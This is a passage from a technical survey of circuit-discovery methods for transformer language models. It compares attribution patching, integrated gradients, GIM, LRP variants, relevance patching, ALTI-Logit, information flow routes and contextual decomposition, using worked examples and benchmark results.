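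Gradient-based scores are zero for every component if the metric's gradient is zero when the model is intact. KL divergence, which Conmy and colleagues preferred for ACDC, has this problem because it is at its minimum, zero, at that point. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using measures such as the logit difference.

Kramár and colleagues also describe a failure that can occur without any flat curve. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly but lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by only 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. Their correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer with that layer's gradient set to zero, then averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. This recovered some of the neurons that the original estimate had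 missed most badly. It helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to individual prompts.

Linear estimates are also worse for large changes. Nanda compared attribution patching with real patching on the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for the outputs of heads, their queries, keys and values, and most whole layers, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP block.

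Much of the error in gradient estimates for the residual stream comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it. For example, suppose the stream has two numbers, normalisation scales it to length one, and patching changes it from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The first number falls by 1. But at (1, 0), slightly increasing that number only makes the vector longer, and the rescaling cancels the increase. The gradient for that number is therefore zero, and the estimate misses the effect of the entire fall. A single head usually changes only a small part of the stream, mostly in directions that normalisation does not cancel, so its score is much less affected.

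Nanda's explanation for the first MLP block is that later layers of GPT-2 small use its output much as they would use the token vectors themselves. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, and the model need not behave smoothly between two of them, so the slope at "John" may be a poor guide to the model's behavior at "Mary". Syed and colleagues' results for edges fit this explanation. The worst errors they examined in the Python task were all on edges from the token and position embeddings, and they suggest that mixtures of embeddings are abnormal inputs for the model.

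### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with flat regions by averaging the gradient along the whole path between two values:

effect = (õ − o) · ∫₀¹ F′(o + α(õ − o)) dα

Here F′ is the gradient, and α moves the activation from its original value to the counterfactual one. In the example above, the activation goes from 3 to 0. The gradient is 0 for the first two thirds of the path and 1 for the last third, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the change in activation, −3, gives the true effect, −1.

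A computer has to approximate the average with a limited number of steps. With five equally spaced points (3.0, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6), only the last has a gradient of 1, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. Sundararajan and colleagues used between 20 and 300 steps.

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients for inputs, and proved that the scores of all inputs add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline. They call this property completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit. Different ways of dividing the credit can give the same total. For example, with the function min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight path from the baseline to the input. A rule from game theory, which averages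 over the orders in which the inputs could change, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

There are two main ways to apply the idea to circuits. Hanna and colleagues interpolate the inputs by blending the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions. They run the model on each blend and average the gradients. Each edge's score is its full change in activation times the averaged gradient. With five steps, this takes about five times as much computation as edge attribution patching.

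Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024 to interpolate the activations instead. The model runs on the original prompt while a component's activation moves in steps from one saved value to the other. For a single component, this follows the same path as a real patch, so with enough steps the result is exact. But components in different layers have to move in separate runs, because changing an early layer also changes what later layers compute. Five steps in a 12-layer model, with an attention and an MLP stage in each layer, take at least 120 runs. Blending inputs takes fewer runs because every component moves at once, but for the same reason the scores may differ from the true patching effects.

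Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject-verb agreement, plain edge attribution patching found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, partly because it gave too low a score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, where Nanda also had problems. Interpolating the inputs corrected this. Across the six tasks, input interpolation produced circuits at least as faithful as those from plain gradients, and about as faithful as those from the slower activation method. But on the Mary and John sentences, scored by logit difference, circuits built from real patching quickly exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at 0.6.

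The interpolated scores improved on plain gradients by better identifying the few dozen most important edges. They correlated above 0.8 with the true effects on every task, but their individual errors were still large and not always smaller than those of plain gradients. The intermediate blends may not matter much, since averaging the gradients at the original and counterfactual prompts, with no blending, did as well on five of the six tasks. A gradient taken at the counterfactual prompt can reveal a component that is on a flat part of the curve at the original prompt.

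### When two tokens carry the same information

All these methods estimate the effect of changing one component, so, like real patching, they can miss components that substitute for one another. For example, an attention head might attend to three tokens with scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing a token means leaving it out of the softmax, so its weight is redistributed among the others.

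| Tokens removed | Attention weights | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 | 0.99 |
| First | 0, 0.982, 0.018 | 0.98 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Removing either of the first two tokens changes the output by only about 0.01, because nearly all of the removed token's weight shifts to the other. Anyone testing them separately would conclude that neither matters, even though together they account for the entire output.

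Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are another case of compensation, but there different heads take over, whereas here it happens within a single softmax. Edin and colleagues show that the gradient for the score aⱼ of token j is

∂F/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

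where sₖ is the attention weight on token k and gₖ is the gradient with respect to that weight. If the tokens with large weights all contribute equally, the differences between them are zero. Only tokens with tiny weights remain in the sum. In the example, the gradient for the first score is 0.495 × 0.009 × (1 − 0), or about 0.0045, even though the gradient for its weight is 1. Raising the first score takes weight mainly from the second token, which carries the same value.

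Neither integrated gradients along the first score alone nor a real patch of that score would help, because changing it alone has little effect. To see how common the problem is, Edin and colleagues searched the most important attention weights for cases where at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients. They found such cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

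### Gradient Interaction Modifications

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a method from Edin and colleagues, uses the same formula and forward passes as edge attribution patching but changes how the backward pass computes gradients.

The first change targets self-repair. Before computing gradients through an attention head, GIM recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which halves all the scores. In the three-token example, the weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The third token now has enough weight for its different value to affect the sum, and the gradients for the first two scores become at least three times as large. The temperature is a practical choice and is not derived from the joint effect, but Edin and colleagues found that the new gradients came closer than ordinary ones to the effect of removing two scores together.

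GIM also freezes layer normalisation, treating the scaling factor as a constant. Normally, when one component's output shrinks, normalisation scales up everything else in the stream, which hides part of the reduction. Freezing the factor would give the correct estimate, −1, for the two-number stream above. Nanda had suggested the same change, but warned that it would be wrong wherever a model uses normalisation as part of its computation.

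The last change, gradient normalisation, corrects double counting in products. An attention score is a query times a key, and both depend on the same stream. Suppose the stream is the single number 3, the query is 4 times it and the key 5 times it. The score is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting the stream to zero removes all 180. But the gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, which gives an estimate of 3 × 120 = 360. GIM halves the gradient at such products. It does so for queries and keys, for attention weights and values, and for the gates that many newer MLP blocks use. Halving is too crude when a component feeds mainly into the query or mainly into the key, as Edin and colleagues acknowledge. (Relevance patching, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses in place of integrated gradients, is another method that changes the backward pass.)

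### How well the corrections work

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the benchmark *MIB*, using GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were the Mary and John sentences, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. *MIB* builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plots their faithfulness against their size. The performance score is the area under this curve (higher is better), and the distance score is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1 (lower is better). The averages below cover eleven model-task pairs.

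| Method | Cost | Performance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | Two forward passes, one backward | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| With interpolated activations | Grows with steps × layers | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| With interpolated inputs | Grows with steps | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | About the same as the first row | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM had a higher performance score than the other three in all eleven cases. It also beat real edge-by-edge patching in two of the three cases where results for both exist. This is possible because patching measures each edge alone, while the circuits contain many edges at once. But a score above 1 means the circuits outperform the full model, and GIM only tied with interpolated inputs on distance.

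Edin and colleagues think GIM is better at telling helpful components from harmful ones, which the distance score doesn't measure because it ranks edges by absolute value. They also object that this score penalises methods for correctly including harmful components. But those components are part of the model's computation, so GIM's tie on the distance score is more informative about whether a circuit describes the model than its lead on the other score.

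They also used GIM to score input words, in seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and on six datasets covering question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. The baselines included gradient times input, integrated gradients, and two methods that pass the output score back through the network by special rules, DeepLIFT and AttnLRP. One of the two measures was comprehensiveness, the average drop in the output as the highest-scoring words are replaced. With Llama-3.2 1B on the question-answering dataset BoolQ, comprehensiveness was 0.18 for gradient times input, 0.20 for integrated gradients, 0.66 for AttnLRP and 0.69 for GIM. GIM had the best result in most combinations of model and dataset, but AttnLRP was often close and sometimes better.

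To see which changes mattered, Edin and colleagues removed them one at a time, but only for input words, which take less computation to test than circuits. In the same Llama and BoolQ case, comprehensiveness fell from 0.69 to 0.36 without frozen normalisation and to 0.45 without gradient normalisation, but only to 0.68 without the softmax temperature. Removing the temperature sometimes helped, raising comprehensiveness from 0.51 to 0.62 for Qwen-2.5 1.5B on the fact-checking dataset FEVER. In other cases the temperature clearly improved results, but its contribution was the smallest and least consistent of the three. Although attention self-repair is well documented, most of GIM's gain on input words came from the two normalisation corrections, and nobody has run the same comparison for circuits.

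The effect of each change also depends on the others. For Gemma-2 2B on BoolQ, plain attribution scored 0.09. Adding only frozen normalisation gave 0.08, only gradient normalisation 0.44, and only the softmax temperature 0.09, but adding all three gave 0.59. Edin and colleagues don't have a full theoretical explanation for why the combination works so well. They chose the temperature using Gemma-2 2B's results on two of the six datasets, so those results don't test it independently.

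GIM's advantage also varies by layer. In a comparison on three models, GIM did best in the early layers, but interpolating the inputs did slightly better in the middle and late layers.

The change under study determines whether a larger score for a redundant token is more accurate. GIM assumes that a change in an early component affects all the interacting attention scores together. If the counterfactual prompt alters both tokens in the three-token example, their joint effect is relevant. If it alters only the first, the output changes by only about 0.01, and a method that reports a larger effect overstates it.

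## Dividing the output among components

Some methods divide the score a model gave among its components, so that the shares add up to the whole. Patching instead measures how much the output would change if a component had a different value, and gradients estimate that change. The best-known method for dividing the score is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to score the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early adaptation of LRP to transformers, scored attention heads, so it stopped the backward pass at the layer of interest instead of continuing to the input words.

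### Passing the score backward

The usual word for a share is relevance. The output's relevance is its own value, such as the logit difference, and LRP passes this total back through the model one layer at a time. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, write the principle as a chain of equal sums:

Σ R (input tokens) = Σ R (layer 1) = … = Σ R (layer L) = logit

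This is the conservation principle. It fixes the total but not how to divide it within a layer, so each type of layer also needs a rule. In a linear layer, each input gets relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_i w_ij / z_j) · R_j

Here z_i is an input, w_ij is its weight in output j, z_j is the value of output j, and R_j is the relevance output j has already received from later layers.

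Suppose a unit has inputs 1 and 2, with weights 3 and −1. Its output is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. If the output's relevance is 1, the first input gets a relevance of 3 and the second gets −2, which add up to 1. The negative relevance means the second input lowered the output. If the relevance passed back from the later layers were 10 instead, the inputs would get 30 and −20.

When the contributions to a unit nearly cancel, z_j is close to zero, so the shares can be much larger than the total they divide and the division becomes unstable. Many implementations therefore add a small constant to the denominator. The model's own constants, called biases, also absorb some relevance, so the relevances of the input tokens add up exactly to the logit only if all biases are zero. Arras and colleagues note that setting the biases to zero is a useful way to check the code.

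Gradient times input also gives 3 and −2 in this example, because the gradients of a linear unit are its weights. Arras and colleagues prove that it agrees with LRP for any linear layer, so the two methods differ only where a transformer is not linear.

### Rules for a transformer

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) argued that attention heads and layer normalisation cause most of the unreliability of gradient-based explanations. Because of layer normalisation, doubling the final residual stream doesn't change the logit, so the logit's gradient in that direction is zero. The shares that gradient times input gives to the 157 pieces of GPT-2 small's final stream therefore add up to zero, whatever the logit is. Ali and colleagues treat the scaling factor as a constant, which makes the shares add up to the logit again, apart from biases.

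They treat the attention weights as constants too, so a head's output is a fixed weighted sum of its values. All its relevance goes to the values, and none to the queries and keys that determined the weights.

For the activation functions in MLP blocks, LRP passes the output's relevance to the input unchanged. This is equivalent to replacing the function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. Many newer MLP blocks also multiply pairs of numbers, one of which gates the other, and LRP gives each factor half of the product's relevance. If 2 × 3 = 6 has a relevance of 6, each factor gets 3. With gradient times input, the 2 has a gradient of 3 and the 3 has a gradient of 2, so each gets 6 and the total is 12, twice the product's relevance. GIM's frozen normalisation and halved gradients are equivalent to LRP's rules for normalisation and products, although Edin and colleagues present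 GIM as a correction to gradients.

Arras and colleagues show that all of this can be done with an ordinary backward pass, by marking certain quantities as constants in the code and then computing gradient times input. Marking them changes the model's gradients but not its outputs. Compared with an existing toolbox that calculates relevances explicitly at each layer, this method was nearly twice as fast on BERT, an older model that reads a whole sentence at once, and about 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2 1B.

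### Credit for where a head looks

An explanation that treats attention weights as constants can show which words a head drew on but not why. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) regard this as a failure of faithfulness. Their variant also sends relevance through the attention weights. Where weights and values are multiplied, each receives half the relevance. The weights' half then passes back through the softmax to the attention scores, where queries and keys share it equally. They tested the method on vision transformers and on language models including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b, and reported more faithful explanations than alternative methods produced.

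The softmax step does not conserve relevance. Arras and colleagues show that the softmax rule is gradient times input. The head from the previous section attends to three tokens with scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 0.99. If the attention weights are treated as constants, the first two values get about 0.495 each, together the whole output. With AttnLRP, those two values get about 0.25 each, and the attention weights get the other half, 0.495 in total. But the softmax is nearly flat at this point, so only 0.018 reaches the scores and the remaining 0.48 is lost.

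Arras and colleagues defend the loss by arguing that a softmax produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a bias. That is reasonable for a head that spreads its attention evenly by default. In the example, though, the high scores keep the head from attending to the third token, and AttnLRP gives them almost no credit, for the same reason that ordinary gradients give them almost none.

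*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared AttnLRP with relevance propagation that holds attention weights constant, using BERT on film reviews. It checked both against leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the logit changes when a single word is masked. On the short texts in SST, relevance with constant attention weights had a correlation of 0.52 with these scores, and AttnLRP had 0.22. On the longer reviews in IMDB, the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The paper also switched off the softmax rule in only some layers and found that the gains came mostly from the middle and later layers.

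They conclude that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error. This conclusion depends on the quality of the reference, which their other results raise doubts about. They also removed words cumulatively, first in order from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two curves. A larger gap means the scores better separate important words from unimportant ones.

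| Scores used to order the words | Gap on SST | Gap on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |

By this measure, AttnLRP is slightly ahead on SST and slightly behind on IMDB. On the longer reviews, both methods are far better than leave-one-out. A long review may contain several words that express the same opinion, and masking one of them changes little. So a method that disagrees with leave-one-out may be detecting something that removing single words misses.

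You et al. also found that splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors makes the result depend on how the product is grouped. With (2 × 3) × 4 = 24, the 4 gets 12 and the 2 and 3 get 6 each. With 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and 4 get 6 each, although setting any of the three to zero would remove the whole 24 in either case. They built two small image classifiers without a softmax that shared their weights and computed the same function, but multiplied the queries, keys and values in a different order. Their relevances had a correlation of only 0.79. In a standard transformer, the softmax comes between the multiplications, which prevents this regrouping. There is no good reason for a factor to count half as much because it was multiplied in earlier, even if it is not obviously wrong for an explanation of how a network computes to depend on the order of operations.

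### Relevance patching

LRP as described so far has no counterfactual prompt. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, added one by putting LRP's coefficients into the attribution patching formula. LRP multiplies an activation o by a coefficient ρ to get its relevance, and relevance patching (RelP) multiplies the change in activation by the same coefficient:

ΔF(o) ≈ (õ − o) · ρ

This method differs from attribution patching only in using ρ instead of the gradient, so it still requires two forward passes and one backward pass.

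The flat unit from the previous section, min(a, 1), shows how this can help. Its activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, so the true effect is −1, but its gradient at 3 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. LRP uses the ratio of output to input, 1/3, which makes RelP's estimate (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1. This estimate is exact because the counterfactual activation is zero. If the activation changed from 3 to 2 instead, the output would stay at 1. Attribution patching would correctly predict no change, while RelP would predict a drop of 1/3.

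Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested whether the exchange is worthwhile in real models, using the Mary and John task. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names swap roles, and patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs in eight models. The table gives each method's correlation with the effects of real activation patching, where 1 is perfect. "AtP" is attribution patching.

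| Model | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
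| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of only 0.006, while RelP reached 0.956. RelP also did much better on the residual stream and the first MLP block, where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable.

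There was less to gain for attention outputs, because attribution patching already did well in six of the eight models. In those six, RelP added at most 0.03, and it did slightly worse in GPT-2 Small. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list holding the attention weights constant as a rule for transformers, but they did not apply it in these tests. Attention kept its ordinary gradients, so the improvement came from the rules for the other parts of the model.

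Qwen2-7B, the largest model, also had the lowest RelP correlations, between 0.55 and 0.62. One model is too few to establish a trend, but larger models are where researchers most need a cheap substitute for patching. Correlation is also a lenient measure, since estimates that were all twice too large would still score 1. In a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, circuits built with RelP were about as faithful as circuits built with ten steps of integrated gradients, at a fraction of the cost. (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* applies RelP to single neurons.)

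### Adding up contributions on the way forward

Other methods divide the output without any backward pass. The simplest is direct logit attribution, which scores each component by what it adds directly to a logit. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, write the logit of a word w as

logit_w = x⁰ · U_w + Σ_l a_l · U_w + Σ_l m_l · U_w

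where x⁰ is the starting vector, a_l and m_l are the attention and MLP outputs of layer l, and U_w is the vector for w in the model's output table. For a logit difference, we use U_Mary − U_John. If a head writes (1.0, 0.5) and that difference is (2, −1), the head's direct contribution is 1.5.

The calculation holds the final normalisation scale constant. It traces the output back only one step, so earlier components get no credit for what they supplied to later ones.

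Ferrando and colleagues' method, ALTI-Logit, traces contributions to the logit back to the input words. With attention weights and normalisation scales held constant, an attention block's output is a sum of vectors, one from each position it attended to, and each vector adds its own amount to the logit. But by the middle of the model, the residual stream at a position no longer represents just the word there, because earlier heads have mixed in information from other words. ALTI-Logit estimates the proportions of this mixture at each layer and multiplies them through the layers.

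In the paper's example, the model predicts "time" after "Once upon a". Two positions contribute 10 and 4 to the logit. If "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter of the vector at the second, its total contribution is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. ALTI-Logit does not trace the MLP blocks' own contributions to the logit back to the words. The word scores therefore add up to the logit only when the MLP blocks' contributions are included, and a word that matters mainly through its effect on an MLP block may get a low score.

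Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, build a graph instead of a list of scores. They start from the final vector at the last position and ask which of the vectors that were added together there were important. They keep those above a threshold, move to the positions the vectors came from, and repeat. A vector z counts as important if it lies close to the sum y that it helps to form:

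closeness(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

The bars denote the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Each incoming vector's importance is its closeness divided by the total closeness of all the incoming vectors. ALTI-Logit estimates its mixing proportions with a measure from the same earlier work.

Suppose a stream receives (7, 2) and (−3, 0), so their sum is (4, 2), with a length of 6. The first vector is at a distance of 3 from the sum, so its closeness is 6 − 3 = 3. The second is at a distance of 9, which exceeds the sum's length, so its closeness is 0. The first therefore gets 100% of the importance, even though removing the second would change the sum to (7, 2). A component that mainly works against the others can thus change the result a lot and still be left out of the graph. The measure also isn't specific to any particular answer, so the route found for "Mary" reflects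 everything in the final vector, including information unrelated to names.

Ferrando and Voita also treat attention weights and normalisation scales as constants. They keep each MLP block as a single edge, so it tends to get a higher importance than any one head.

The method took 5 seconds to extract a graph for the Mary and John task, compared with the 8 minutes that Conmy and colleagues reported for ACDC. It needs no counterfactual prompts, so it also works on ordinary text. Ferrando and Voita ran it with Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences from web pages, whereas patching would have needed a suitable partner for every sentence. In GPT-2 small, the graphs for the Mary and John task consisted largely of heads in the published circuit. They also contained several heads that were active on almost every prompt, but these disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with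 three different names.

Ferrando and Voita argue that patching is fragile because its results depend on the contrasting prompt. Their example is the task of naming a later year, for which earlier researchers had used a contrasting prompt whose first year ended in 01. When Ferrando and Voita compared information flow on the original and contrasting prompts, the same heads were important on both, since the model still has to compare numbers to avoid "00" after "01". Those heads became less important when the first year ended in 00. This is a good reason to choose the contrast carefully, but the same concern applies equally to the subtraction that they use to remove generic heads. Without a contrast, the graphs also include components that are not specific to the task. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both methods to study multilingual models, notes that information flow routes tend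 to give larger circuits with more generic components than path patching does.

### Splitting every activation in two

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T), which follows one component's contribution forward through the rest of the model. CD-T writes each activation as β + γ, where β is the part that comes from the component under study and γ is everything else. For an attention head, β starts as the head's output on the prompt minus its average output over many prompts, and γ starts as that average. Mean ablation uses the same division, since removing β leaves the mean.

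At a linear layer, the method transforms β and γ separately and splits the bias between them in proportion to their sizes. When two quantities are multiplied, only the product of their β parts counts as relevant. For instance, if a query is 2 + 1 and a key is 3 + 1, with β written first, their product is 3 × 4 = 12. The relevant part is 2 × 3 = 6. The other 6 goes to γ, even though it includes 2 × 1 and 1 × 3, which also depend on the component. At the softmax, the method computes attention weights from the relevant scores alone and assigns γ the difference between these and the true weights.

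CD-T therefore doesn't hold attention weights constant, and the two parts always add up to the true activation. Hsu and colleagues describe the equations as involving no approximation, which is correct for the sums, but the way the terms are divided is a convention. One could just as well assign the mixed terms to β, which would make the component look more important.

To build a circuit, Hsu and colleagues first measure how relevant each head is to the output. The heads with the highest scores join the circuit and become the targets of the next round. The rounds continue until the circuit performs about as well as the model or stops improving. The procedure also removes heads that do not help. For targets inside the model, the score is the size of β divided by the size of γ. The score has no sign, so it does not distinguish heads that raise the right answer's logit from heads that lower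 it. This limits interpretation, but it helps the method find the negative name movers that ACDC missed when it used logit difference.

Hsu and colleagues compared CD-T with ACDC and edge attribution patching (both scored by component here) on the Mary and John, year and Python tasks. CD-T scored 0.97 on average for recovering the heads in the published circuits, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It took seconds, while ACDC often took hours. When Hsu and colleagues added heads in order of importance, CD-T's circuits reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than edge attribution patching's on all three tasks. The hand-built circuits outperformed both methods' circuits of the same size. They did not test edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which they expected to perform similarly but need more computation.

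The circuits found with CD-T contain only attention heads, like the hand-built Mary and John circuit. The equations can carry β through MLP blocks, and Hsu and colleagues say the method could score those blocks too, but they did not try it.

### Does the heatmap land on the subject?

Arras and colleagues ran the first direct comparison of ALTI-Logit with LRP and AttnLRP, along with two gradient methods, on the agreement task. They used about 28,600 Wikipedia sentences derived from the collection of Linzen and colleagues, and explained the logit difference between the verb form the model preferred and the alternative. A good explanation should assign a high score to the subject of the verb. The subject labels follow human grammar, but an automatic parser assigned them and no person checked each sentence. The table gives the share of correctly predicted sentences in which the subject was among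 the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP (constant attention) | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient size | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
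| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |

Random scores would give about 0.08 for BERT, 0.28 for GPT-2 and 0.24 for Llama, so gradient times input performed at chance on GPT-2 small. Attribution patching is based on the same formula, but it uses a counterfactual prompt and scores components instead of words.

ALTI-Logit came first on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama, both by a wide margin. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the two models have mostly similar parts. One hint from their example heatmaps is that, on Llama, ALTI-Logit also gave a high score to the special token that marks the beginning of the text, which took one of the top two places.

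The choice of measure also affected the results. When Arras and colleagues measured the fraction of positive relevance that fell on the subject, LRP narrowly overtook ALTI-Logit on GPT-2, and no method exceeded 0.41 on any model. Another measure required a positive score for the subject and a zero or negative score for every other word. Gradient times input scored highest on this measure, but only close to chance. Arras and colleagues reasonably conclude that the measure rests on a false assumption, since a word that isn't the subject may still help the model.

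Errors in the annotation can also change the results. In an earlier, similar test on GPT-2 small, Ferrando and colleagues found that ALTI-Logit agreed with grammar better than the gradient methods did. But they marked the first subject in each sentence, which may belong to a different verb when the sentence has several clauses. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 with these annotations and 0.81 with corrected subjects, on a scale where 1 means the subject always ranks first.

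Even with perfect annotation, a heatmap's agreement with it only shows that the heatmap picked the word a grammarian would pick, which may not be the word the model used. In "Many people have", for example, both "many" and "people" indicate that the verb should be plural. Ferrando and colleagues left out two sets of sentences for this reason. If a model relied on "many", a faithful heatmap would score lower than an unfaithful one that highlighted "people". A program that ran a parser and highlighted the subject would get a perfect score without examining the model. ALTI-Logit gives a high score to the beginning-of-text token, and we cannot tell from the annotation whether this is a mistake or reflects something that Llama does with that token.

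The test is more informative when no other word in the sentence could have supplied the verb's number. Arras and colleagues say that every sentence has at least one attractor between the subject and the verb. Since they kept only correct predictions, the model must have got the number from somewhere other than the attractor, and often the subject is the only candidate. Yet in all five of their example heatmaps the subject comes immediately before the verb, where a method that favoured recent words would also do well. The annotation is most useful for exposing failures. When gradient times input finds the subject no more often than chance in sentences that GPT-2 small gets right, a fault in the method is the more likely explanation.

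### What a constant cannot explain

A method's explanation omits everything the method treats as a constant. In the Mary and John circuit, the S-inhibition heads have most of their effect by changing the queries of the name movers, which changes where those heads attend. If the attention weights are constants, no relevance can travel along that path. LRP would then show that the name movers copied "Mary", but would credit the S-inhibition heads only for what they contribute in other ways. Information flow routes can still include an S-inhibition head, because it writes a large vector at a position on the route, but the graph would not show that this vector changed where a later head attended.

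A defender of these methods can reply that the constants are used only to calculate scores. The model itself still runs with its real attention and normalisation, and researchers can test the scores on it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this by comparing RelP with activation patching, and Hsu and colleagues did it by ablating everything outside their circuits. If a linear approximation predicts the results of real interventions with a correlation of 0.95, there is reason to trust it somewhat, even if its assumptions are crude.

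That defence supports the ranking of components on the tasks and models where someone has run the test. It does not show that the shares divide the logit correctly. The rules force the shares to add up, and the half-and-half rule would still conserve the total if it gave one factor 90%. Testing whole components also does not check the paths between them. A head could get the right total even if credit for its influence on another head's queries went to its direct effect. Comparisons with annotated subjects do not help here because they involve no intervention on the model.

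RelP's success is also weak support for treating attention weights as constant, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left that rule out of their tests. To find out why head 9.9 attends to "Mary", a researcher would have to patch the head's queries or use a method, such as AttnLRP or CD-T, that passes credit through them.

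## Learned masks, and how the methods rank on a shared benchmark

Patching, gradients and relevance propagation score each component or edge separately. Researchers then combine the highest-scoring ones and check whether they work as a circuit. Mask learning instead searches for the whole circuit at once. It gives every component or edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts these weights by gradient descent, while the model's parameters stay fixed.

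### Training a mask

A weight of 1 keeps the component's activation and a weight of 0 replaces it with the one from the counterfactual prompt. Anything in between blends the two:

o* = α · o + (1 − α) · õ

Here α is the weight, o is the component's activation in the current run, and õ is its saved counterfactual value. If a head's output is 3, its counterfactual output is 1 and its weight is 0.75, later layers receive 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5. Earlier components are partly replaced too, so the head computes o from altered inputs.

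Training has to preserve the behaviour while keeping few components. A typical loss adds the two aims together:

loss = KL divergence from the intact model + λ · Σ α

The second term is the sum of all the weights. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how strongly training pushes the weights towards zero. After training, the researcher rounds each weight to 0 or 1, and the components with a weight of 1 form the circuit.

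Training all the weights together helps with redundant components, which patching one at a time tends to miss. When two heads are redundant and the weight of one has fallen, lowering the other's weight starts to damage the output, so that weight stays high. But the penalty also favors dropping the duplicate, so the resulting circuit can be faithful and still omit a head that has the same function as one it includes.

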